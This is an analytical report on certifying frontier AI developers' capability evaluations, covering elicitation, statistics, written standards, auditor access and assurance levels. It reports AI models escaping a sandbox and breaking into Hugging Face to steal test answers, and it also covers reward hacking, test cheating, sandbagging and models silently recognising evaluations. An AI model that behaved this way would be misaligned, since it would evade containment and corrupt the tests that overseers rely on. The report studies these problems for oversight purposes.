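# Who could certify the quality of frontier AI developers' own capability testing

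## What certifying a capability test would mean

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current ability. They run capability evaluations, which test those models for skills that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers usually run these tests before release, and the results help determine what protections a model needs and who may use it. Governments, customers and the public therefore depend on a measurement made by the company that wants to sell the product. Under certification, an outside body would examine the developer's testing and sign a statement about its quality.

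### From question set to release decision

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the main forms of evaluation. Some are question sets that software grades automatically. In agent tasks, a model uses software tools to work through a problem with many steps. In red teaming, experts probe the model by hand. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

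ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, is an example of a capability test that feeds into a decision. University researchers published it in May 2026, with feedback from AI developers. According to the programmer Simon Willison, it has 898 tasks that require a model to turn real software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI runs ExploitGym on its models inside a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no connection to the internet or to the company's other systems. It switches off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work because, as it explained in an August 2026 technical report, the score would otherwise not reflect what the model can really do.

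Switching off filters is one part of elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. Other parts are better prompts, more tools, repeated attempts and further training. A half-hearted effort produces a low score, which makes the model look harmless. The AI Security Institute admitted that its own methods had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker would.

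The score then needs a threshold to compare it with. OpenAI sets out its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, its published rules on which abilities it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. ExploitGym is one of the evaluations that inform decisions under the framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find previously unknown security holes and turn them into attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without human guidance. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved copies and closer monitoring among the new measures.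 Because of the finding, OpenAI also limited how its staff could use Astra before release.

Deciding whether a score means a model has reached a threshold takes judgement, sometimes a lot of it. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A year earlier it had resolved a similar doubt the other way. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for stricter safeguards, so it released the model under them. The thresholds differ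 and both decisions may have been right, but in each case the company itself decided how much doubt was too much. Outsiders can review such a decision only from what the company publishes, as the group MCNAIR did with Anthropic's CB-2 finding for the later Claude Mythos 5.1.

Developers do most of this work themselves for practical reasons. Before release, only the developer has the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which let it remove filters, retrain the model for a test or repeat the test after a change. Detailed knowledge of how an attack might unfold is often too sensitive to share widely. Time is also short. The AI Security Institute estimated that a quick automated round takes one to two weeks, including reporting, and that a full exercise with experts takes several weeks. The company sets its own thresholds, so it interprets the results against them and writes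 the system card. Outsiders sometimes supply the questions, as they did with ExploitGym, but the developer normally runs the test and decides what the score means.

### Evaluation, verification, audit, certification, accreditation

People use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, which causes much confusion about outside checks. An evaluation tests the model. Verification checks a particular claim, for instance that the developer ran ExploitGym on the same version of the model that it released. An audit is a systematic outside examination of a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria. It usually includes many verifications, and the auditor may run evaluations too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that the auditor must have deep access to non-public information, under secure arrangements.

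Certification builds on an audit or similar examination. It is a signed statement by an outside body that something meets a stated standard. An audit doesn't need such a standard, because it can check a company against the company's own promises. Accreditation is a higher body's formal recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for AI auditors and also an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raised the same issue about the White House's recent agreement with AI companies. Desai has an interest in the outcome, as head of a firm that sells accredited AI assessments.

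Each layer depends on the ones beneath it. A certificate will mislead if the original evaluation measured the wrong thing, even if an accredited assessor audited the company thoroughly and signed in good faith.

Certifying a capability test would mean vouching that the test gives a trustworthy reading of what the model can do. This is a smaller claim than certifying that the model is safe, since a sound test can show that a model is dangerous. The AI Security Institute wrote that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a system is safe. Even the smaller claim is hard to support. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

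### Four things a certificate could cover

A certifier could vouch for the test itself, confirming that its tasks, scoring and threshold capture the ability that matters. Coverage is a common weak point. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of low ability in the others. Even a carefully run test can therefore miss a capability if it covers too few areas.

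A certificate could also cover how the developer ran the test. The same 898 tasks will produce quite different scores depending on whether the filters are on, how good the model's tools are and how many attempts it gets at each task. Anthropic reports ExploitGym results for its own models, and OpenAI also uses the test, but the two companies' scores aren't comparable unless someone knows how each company ran it.

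Certification would also need to cover whether the published report is true. Two days after issuing its June 2026 system card, Anthropic corrected several errors, including the setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark. That error was minor and the company acknowledged it, but a selective account of a weapons test would be much harder for a reader to spot. An auditor who relies on documents chosen by the company may also miss it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to express how much confidence an audit can give, and say the top two are not yet feasible. The best current practice is at the lowest level, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest.

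Lastly, a certifier could confirm that the developer followed its own safety framework, meaning that it ran the promised tests on schedule and acted on the results as the framework requires. An auditor can check much of this from records, even if it can't judge whether the tests were any good.

That makes compliance the easiest certificate to obtain, but a test can comply with the rules and still reveal very little about what a model knows. Suppose a developer's framework requires a test of 200 biology questions before every release, with extra safeguards if the model gets more than 60% right. The framework also requires the developer to test the model as customers will receive it and to count refusals as wrong answers. The model refuses 120 questions, answers 80 and gets 72 of those right. Its score is 36%, so the developer adds no safeguards and publishes the figure accurately. An auditor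 finds that the developer followed every step and certifies compliance. Yet the score was low mainly because the model refused most of the questions. It got 90% of the questions it answered right, and anyone who finds a way round the refusals may have an expert biology assistant.

### Why not leave it to the developers

A developer that finds a dangerous ability may have to delay a release or pay for more safeguards, so it has an incentive to prefer a low score. Brundage and colleagues point to the poor record of companies "checking their own homework" in other industries. They also argue that publishing more will not solve the problem. Public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or let a reader tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Some of the missing details should stay secret, and many need an expert to interpret them. An independent body also chooses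 which risks to test for, an advantage the AI Security Institute stresses.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work at organisations that assess AI models, so they too have a stake in the outcome. The record of other industries shows why an outsider should examine developers' testing, but it doesn't show that an outsider can tell a good capability test from a bad one.

A security breach at Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, illustrates the argument. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and it did not know whose AI had broken in.

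Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. It had been running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that it never intended to release. The models got out of their sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI says the compromise took place on 11–13 July and that it detected suspicious activity on 19 July. In late May an internal team had noticed agents getting forbidden internet access, and on 27 June an alert had led staff to an ExploitGym run that they decided not to stop. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

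The incident is evidence about containment and oversight more than about the quality of ExploitGym, and if anything it confirmed that the models' hacking ability was real. But it matters for certification in two ways. First, if a model steals the answers, its score no longer measures what the test was built to measure, so someone has to detect the theft. Second, the company running the test did not know for several days what its models were doing, and the first public report came from the victim. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour, but only after the incident.

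State lawmakers had begun work on outside audits before the OpenAI breach, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, but the breach made the subject urgent in Washington. On 23 July, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government restrict or shut down risky models. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, described it as a response to the breach. The same day, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced a bill with "Independent Evaluation" in its full title, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They are unlikely to have drafted it in the two days since OpenAI's announcement, so the breach probably did more to draw attention to the bill than to prompt it. By September, senators of both parties were demanding information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from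 both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026). The breach also dominated a Senate hearing on 30 September (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

### Who might certify, and who does now

There are four candidates for certifying developers' capability tests. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models themselves and can draw on secret information about threats. Private assessors, non-profit or commercial, examine developers by agreement, and some US bills would have the state license or recognise them as "independent verification organizations". Outside researchers could check developers' results through structured access, which means controlled use of a model or its data without receiving a copy. Disclosure laws would force developers to publish enough about their tests for regulators and the public to judge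 them, though they would not create a certifier in the strict sense.

No body currently certifies frontier developers' capability tests. Illinois has passed a law requiring annual outside audits, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The promise is voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors will assess whether each company's internal controls work, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). An auditor could do that job well without checking whether the company's capability tests measure what the company says they measure.

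## What a sound capability test requires, and which written standards exist

To judge a capability test, a certifier would have to examine the threat that motivates it, the tasks, the elicitation, the number of attempts, the comparison with human experts, the grading, and the reasoning that leads from score to decision. Evaluators broadly agree on this list but agree much less on how good each item has to be, which the written standards mostly don't specify.

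### Threat, threshold and tasks

A testable question specifies who would do the harm, what they could not do without the model, and which result would count as crossing a threshold. "Can the model help with biology?" is too vague. The AI Security Institute wants to set these results in advance for each of its thresholds. It also tries to match its prompts to the threat. If the concern is misuse by a beginner, the prompts should show a beginner's limited knowledge, and testers can copy them from recorded conversations between beginners and AI systems.

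Anthropic's thresholds leave more to judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices, recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Outsiders can check a quantitative threshold more easily, but it helps only if the test measures the right thing.

Evaluators call that property construct validity. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives detailed advice on it. The paper tells evaluators to define the ability precisely, justify their choice of tasks and state what the tasks leave out. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union.

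Dangerous abilities are especially hard to test directly. Testers cannot responsibly ask a model for a pathogen and check whether it works, so they use safer tasks that require similar skills. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, such as isolating viruses and finding out why an experiment failed. It excludes overtly hazardous material, as the non-profit SecureBio explains in its report on a pre-release OpenAI model. A high score shows that a model has practical knowledge of virology laboratory work. Showing that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help requires separate evidence, such as an uplift study.

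Even the answer format can change the result. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined OpenAI's use of an early version of the virology test on its o3 model. OpenAI had the model pick one correct answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. When SecureBio later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format may have hidden the improvement because both models had already reached the highest score it could usefully measure.

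### How hard the testers tried

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) emphasises the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after mistakes. On OpenAI's simulated networks for hacking tests, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed earlier steps to keep the relevant details available. Performance can also depend on the limit on tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. When the AI Security Institute raised that limit from 10 million to 100 million on one hacking test, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI concludes that testers should present such a score as performance with that harness and token limit, not as the most the model can do.

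OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it makes the Codex harness and asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline with it. But the evidence on budgets comes from the institute.

Testers can also overdo elicitation. If they adjust their prompts until the model does well on 100 questions and then report its results on the same 100, the score will be too high. The Network considers this one of the most common and serious mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside two to five questions for first experiments, then using 70–80% to tune the setup and 20–30% for the final score.

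In a test for dangerous abilities, too little effort by the testers is a greater worry than an inflated score, because an inflated score errs towards caution. A certifier can judge effort only from a record of what the testers tried. The Network asks evaluators to keep such a record, including the settings they rejected.

### What 30 failures prove

Suppose a developer gives a model 30 attempts at breaking into a simulated company network, and the model fails every time. The developer would like to report that the model can't do it. If p is the model's true success rate and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

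p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

So the result is still compatible with a success rate of about 9.5%. If the model fails 300 times out of 300, the upper limit drops to about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of this limit.

A 1% success rate may still be too high, because an attacker who can try 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore recommends that testers consider the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. If an attempt costs $20, a 1% success rate means an average of $2,000 per break-in, which many criminals could afford.

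Expert red teaming gives much weaker evidence of this kind. The AI Security Institute wrote that it usually tests each scenario only once because the work takes so much human effort. By the same formula, a single failure puts the upper limit at 95%, which rules out almost nothing, although the experts may learn a great deal from the session.

The formula also treats p as a fixed property of the model, but p depends on the model's harness, prompts, tools and token budget as well. If each of the 300 attempts had a budget of 10 million tokens and an attacker can use 100 million, the 300 failures put no upper limit on the attacker's success rate. Another 3,000 runs at the smaller budget would only make the estimate for that budget more precise. If the model failed because it refused the task, its success rate without refusals could be anything from 0 to 100%.

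When a test is a set of questions, readers need to know what the margin of error covers. SecureBio reported that the pre-release OpenAI model scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on the virology test. Such a small margin probably reflects how much the score varied when the model took the same 322 questions repeatedly. A different set of virology questions could easily have produced a score several points higher or lower. If the 322 questions were a random sample of all those that could have been included, the standard error would be √(0.52 × 0.48 / 322), or about 2.8 percentage points.

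In a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical model that separates such sources of variation and estimates how hard each question is. NIST illustrates the method with results from 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks, and says that in many cases the method measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

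### Human baselines, grading and leaked answers

Readers need to know how well people do on a test to interpret a model's score. One model's score of 52%, for example, was higher than that of every expert who had taken the same test. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini did better than the experts on three of the six tests and about as well on the other three. Their comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

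Testers also have to decide whom to compare the model with. The AI Security Institute lists the choices: how expert the people are, how long they get, whether they may use the internet and whether they have a reason to try hard. If a threshold is "better than experts", a developer could place its model above or below it by choosing different experts and conditions.

Other AI models now do much of the grading. The Network wants evaluators to check these graders against human judgement on a representative sample. Wrong answer keys and missing files can also make a capable model look weak. A model may also look stronger than it is if it finds a shortcut that earns points without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates the longest task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about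 13 hours. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers identified the successes that came from reward hacking. A certifier would need to see the reviewers' decisions, because they roughly halved the result.

A score also loses its meaning if the model has seen the answers, either in its training data or during the test. OpenAI's models were looking for answers when they broke into Hugging Face. According to its published principles for assessing models, SecureBio keeps some questions entirely to itself and checks whether models do worse on them than on the others. It also adds identifiable strings of text to its tests and looks for tasks that may have leaked. It gives developers only summary scores, so they can't tune a model to particular questions. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data withheld from them, initially for models that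 interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

Keeping test questions secret protects a test but makes it harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and gave no example. Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions asked for facts or for reasoning and planning. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, offers a compromise in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Developers would publish one example question with any hazardous details removed.

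### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change its behavior. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. It can come from the model or from staff who make only a half-hearted effort to elicit the model's capabilities.

Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it reason to think that high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. Apollo also read the model's written reasoning and found at least moderate signs in 52% of the samples that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison runs. A model that suspects someone is checking its honesty has a reason to answer honestly, so the high scores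 are weaker evidence against sandbagging than they appear.

This problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported more signs that the model recognised evaluations. Reading a model's reasoning will not catch every case because, as the Network warns, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The Network adds that researchers are still working out how to measure this.

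Testers might catch some silent sandbagging by running two versions of the same test. Suppose a model solves 60% of hacking tasks when the instructions present them as routine security work, but only 40% of equally hard tasks when they are presented as a test of dangerous abilities. Both sets require the same skill, so the gap suggests that the model held back because of what it believed the work was for. Testers who ran only the second version would have taken 40% for the model's real ability.

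A developer that reports a single score on a hacking test has no such comparison, and if the model was performing below its ability, even 300 failures don't establish the limit of what it can do. A certifier could ask for matched versions of important tests. With deeper access to the model, it could also look for hidden ability in other ways.

### From score to conclusion

Even good test results can lead to a bad decision. Reed and colleagues found that none of the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stated concretely what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion about chemical and biological risk. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, and OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally, but readers could not tell what either company would have decided if some results had been above the thresholds and others below. The researchers accept that companies may need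 to weigh the evidence as a whole, but they want each company to publish in advance a set of results that would signal a higher risk, even if it later revises that set.

The conclusion also has to be one that the kind of test can support. Running several models in one standard harness is a fair way to rank them, but OpenAI points out that this may understate what each model could do with a harness built for it. The AI Security Institute advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

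### STREAM and the scores it produced

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report chemical and biological question sets. Its eight authors include staff of METR, SecureBio and the research group GovAI, and they consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover basic facts, such as the number of questions and the exact model version, and also how the company recruited its human experts, how long it had to interpret the results before release and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant. A developer may leave sensitive details out of the report if an independent third party confirms having seen them.

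STREAM states that it rates the reporting of a test, not the test itself. A developer that fully described a poor test could score well. Its first version also leaves out hacking tests, red teaming and uplift studies.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write STREAM, used it to score the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in spring 2025 before the standard existed. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Every report missed the same seven criteria, including an example question and a full account of elicitation. Together, the reports at least partly met the other 16, so the companies could close much of the gap by copying one another.

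The scores depend on the judgement of people who helped write the standard, although they invited the companies to object. They chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, so other developers would probably have scored worse. The scores are a poor guide to the system cards of 2026, and the researchers already thought reporting was becoming more detailed.

The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is more favourable about Anthropic's reporting, noting that the company disclosed its elicitation setup, baselines and numerical measures for biological tests. Reed and colleagues had asked for more detail, enough for a reader to judge whether the elicitation was good. The institute's July 2026 index also praised the tests themselves, crediting Anthropic with strong elicitation and solid evaluations of autonomous research and scheming. However, the index covers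 company safety in general and does not replace a detailed review of each test.

### Other written standards

STREAM appears to be the only technical standard that anyone has used to publish detailed scores of frontier developers' capability reports. The other standards cover different parts of the problem.

AEF-1, a new standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets terms for outside evaluators' work. It requires sufficient access and resources, limits on conflicts of interest, freedom to choose methods and interpret results, transparent reporting, and protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, which helped write it, says that it never accepts funding that depends on its findings, and that developers may ask it to redact confidential business information but not unfavourable results. These rules help readers decide whether to trust the evaluator, but they do not set a minimum number of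 attempts or an adequate level of elicitation. They also give no basis for scoring a developer's own tests, because they apply to outside evaluators.

Government guidance addresses the tests more directly. The Network built its July 2026 document on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had released in January. Both are voluntary and deal with automated tests. The Network's document leaves out agent tasks, red teaming, uplift studies, the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. Those are large omissions for anyone certifying a frontier developer, because the developer's hacking tests are mostly agent tasks and its hardest decisions are about how to interpret results.

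NIST is filling some of the gaps. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guide on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", and CAISI now uses the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments. That method may suit a business choosing software, but a certifier needs a common standard, and customised tests make comparison harder.

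The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. The administration later declined to give key documents about it to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot check a developer's tests against the framework.

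Independent experts drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the European Commission. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity (the test supports its own result), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else can get the same result). It also calls for developers to elicit capabilities as well as realistic attackers could. These requirements are right but general. The code does not specify how many failures are enough or how closely a laboratory question must resemble a real attack, so two competent assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same test.

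BenchRisk rates the benchmarks themselves. McGregor and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, studied 26 popular benchmarks and identified 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, along with 196 remedies. They scored each benchmark for comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity. All 26 carried significant risk on at least one of these. A certifier could use the method to question a developer's choice of test, but not to check whether the developer ran the test properly.

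ISO/IEC 17025 is the general standard for testing and calibration laboratories, written by two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC. Laboratories that test water or building materials use it to show they are competent. It requires impartiality, trained staff, validated methods, estimates of uncertainty and, where possible, comparison with other laboratories. It contains nothing specific to AI, so it leaves the choice of harness and threshold to the laboratory. A water laboratory can validate its method on a sample with a known amount of lead. Validation would be the main obstacle for AI testing because there is no frontier model whose ability to make weapons is already known.

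### Is the science settled enough to certify against?

NIST's proposal for a general standard on AI testing suggests that detailed methods are not ready to be standardized. NIST said it did not expect to prescribe particular methods, because both AI and the ways of testing it are changing so fast. Members of the International Network have doubts about more basic matters. According to the AI Security Institute, participants at one of their discussions noted that evaluations do not always measure risk, and asked what evaluators should prioritize when money and staff are short. The Network also leaves open whether versions of tests that use less computing power count as good practice.

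However, some requirements are better established than others. The statistics of sample size are well understood, as are the reasons for checking graders against human judgment, keeping tuning questions separate from test questions and saving full records. A certifier could require all of these now and refuse to sign without them. There is no comparable agreement on how much elicitation is enough, how to tell whether a model was trying, or how well a score on safe questions predicts real harm.

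One argument for writing standards now is that clinical research benefited from reporting standards, as McCaslin and colleagues point out. They expect to revise STREAM as evaluation methods improve. The comparison works well for reporting, since readers need to know what a tester did even when they disagree about the method, but it is weaker for certifying the test itself. If a standard fixed today's harnesses and budgets, tests that understate what models can do would soon pass, and companies could cite the certificate when critics objected.

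A certifier could still sign a narrow statement, such as "In 300 independent attempts at this simulated network, with this harness and 100 million tokens per attempt, this version of the model never broke in, so at 95% confidence its success rate under these conditions is below 1%." It could also describe how it checked for refusals, leaked answers and sandbagging. No certifier could honestly sign the statement that officials deciding on a release would prefer, that the model cannot break into networks. A better harness might make even the narrow statement irrelevant within months.

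## How much of a model and a company a certifier must see

To sign the narrow statement about 300 failed attempts to break into a simulated network, a certifier has to know that the developer made all 300 with the stated harness, left out no other runs, and later released the same version of the model. It also has to know whether the model was trying. Some of this evidence is in the model and some is in the company's files, so deep access to one can't replace access to the other.

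*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what an outside evaluator can receive into access to the model, information about it, and time. Model access runs from black-box, where the evaluator only sends inputs and reads outputs, to white-box, where it can inspect and change what happens inside the model. Grey-box access lies in between.

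### From the public interface to the weights

An assessor who has only the public product can check how that product behaves, including how often it refuses. This reveals little about the developer's capability tests, because filters hide some of what the model can do and usage limits may keep the assessor from collecting enough results. The assessor would also discover any dangerous ability only after the model was on sale.

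Before release, a developer can switch off the filters around a model and provide a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. The AI Security Institute considers both essential for high-quality evaluations, along with the means to train the model further. With this version, an assessor can tell whether a low score on biology questions comes from missing knowledge or from refusals. It can also run its own attempts at the simulated network and compare the success rate with the developer's. The assessor still can't rule out abilities that its own prompts and tools fail to bring out.

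A model's written reasoning helps an assessor work out why the model succeeded or failed. OpenAI supplied this reasoning, and a version of the model without safeguards, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. Its estimate of how long a task Sol could complete depended on the scoring even more than its estimate for GPT-5.4 had. The estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure, but an assessor who knew only which tasks the model had passed might have reported that figure.

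A model's reasoning is weaker evidence about what it has noticed, since it may recognise a test without mentioning it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported Apollo Research's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned recognising a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. It is hard to tell from this whether Sol recognised tests less often or only mentioned it less.

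With grey-box access, an assessor may also see the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. If the model gives a 3% probability to the right answer to a multiple-choice question, the assessor can read that figure instead of estimating it by asking the question hundreds of times. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples the assessor chooses, can bring out abilities that prompts miss, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do.

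White-box access adds the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. An assessor can search them for signs that the model is withholding an answer or has recognised a test, which isn't possible with access to text alone. These signs are hard to interpret correctly.

Researchers draw the boundaries between these kinds of access differently. Charnock and colleagues count basic fine-tuning as grey-box access, whereas Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, include it only in access close to full white-box. A certificate should therefore list what the assessor was able to do, because readers couldn't tell from "grey-box access" alone whether the assessor could fine-tune the model.

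### What only the company's records show

An assessor with complete control of a model still can't learn from it how often the developer ran a test or which results the developer discarded. Suppose a developer tries five harnesses on a hacking test and reports only the lowest score. An assessor with access to the weights could show that the model can do better, but would need the logs to show that the developer already knew this.

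Charnock and colleagues grade how much a company might share about its internal tests. At the lowest level, a company gives only assurances, as OpenAI once did when it told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. A more open company would describe its methods, sample sizes and margins of error. The most open would hand over full internal reports and raw transcripts, which can reveal whether a poor score reflects a real limit of the model or inadequate testing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all went beyond assurances when they gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

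The materials a certifier needs depend on what it is checking. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three ways to confirm a developer's work:

- **Replication** means running the developer's tests again. It requires a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. It can expose mistakes in how the developer ran a test, but a faithful repeat will also reproduce any flaw in the design.
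- **Methodology review** examines the design on paper. A reviewer might find that a hacking exercise mostly measures puzzle-solving, but will miss errors that occur only when the test runs.
- **Holistic review** follows the reasoning from results to release decision. It can find a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, but the documents describe how a process should work and may not match what happened.

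A certifier that wanted to vouch for a test from design to decision would have to do all three. It would also need to interview staff, because written policies don't show whether anyone objected to a finding or felt pressure to meet a release date. It should choose for itself which logs to read. Brundage and colleagues recommend random samples of logs, comparisons between public and private documents, and protected channels for employees to report problems.

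A certifier also needs enough time. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. A certifier with access to a helpful-only version for two months might well learn more than one with access to the weights for five days.

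### Working on the weights without holding them

A certifier can study a model's weights without having its own copy. With what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, auditors can run any procedure on a model but can't copy its weights. In their comparison, this permits every technique for examining the model that a full copy would, including fine-tuning and studying activations. The auditor can work through a special interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or can come to the company's offices.

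Outside evaluators rarely get unprotected copies of a frontier model's weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of none that received one so that it could keep its test questions secret. People who do get such access tend to have close ties to the developer, for instance as employees.

If the certifier has its own copy of the model, the developer can't watch the tests or secretly replace the model halfway through. Without a copy, the certifier needs other evidence that the model it examined is the one the public uses. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical "signatures" of the two models' outputs.

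### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine model access, company records and time in their AI Assurance Levels. The levels apply to audits of a developer's safety and security as a whole, not only its capability testing.

| Level | Time | Main access | What an audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an interface, with filters on or off; visible reasoning and token probabilities; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
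| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of test logs; decision records; staff interviews | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
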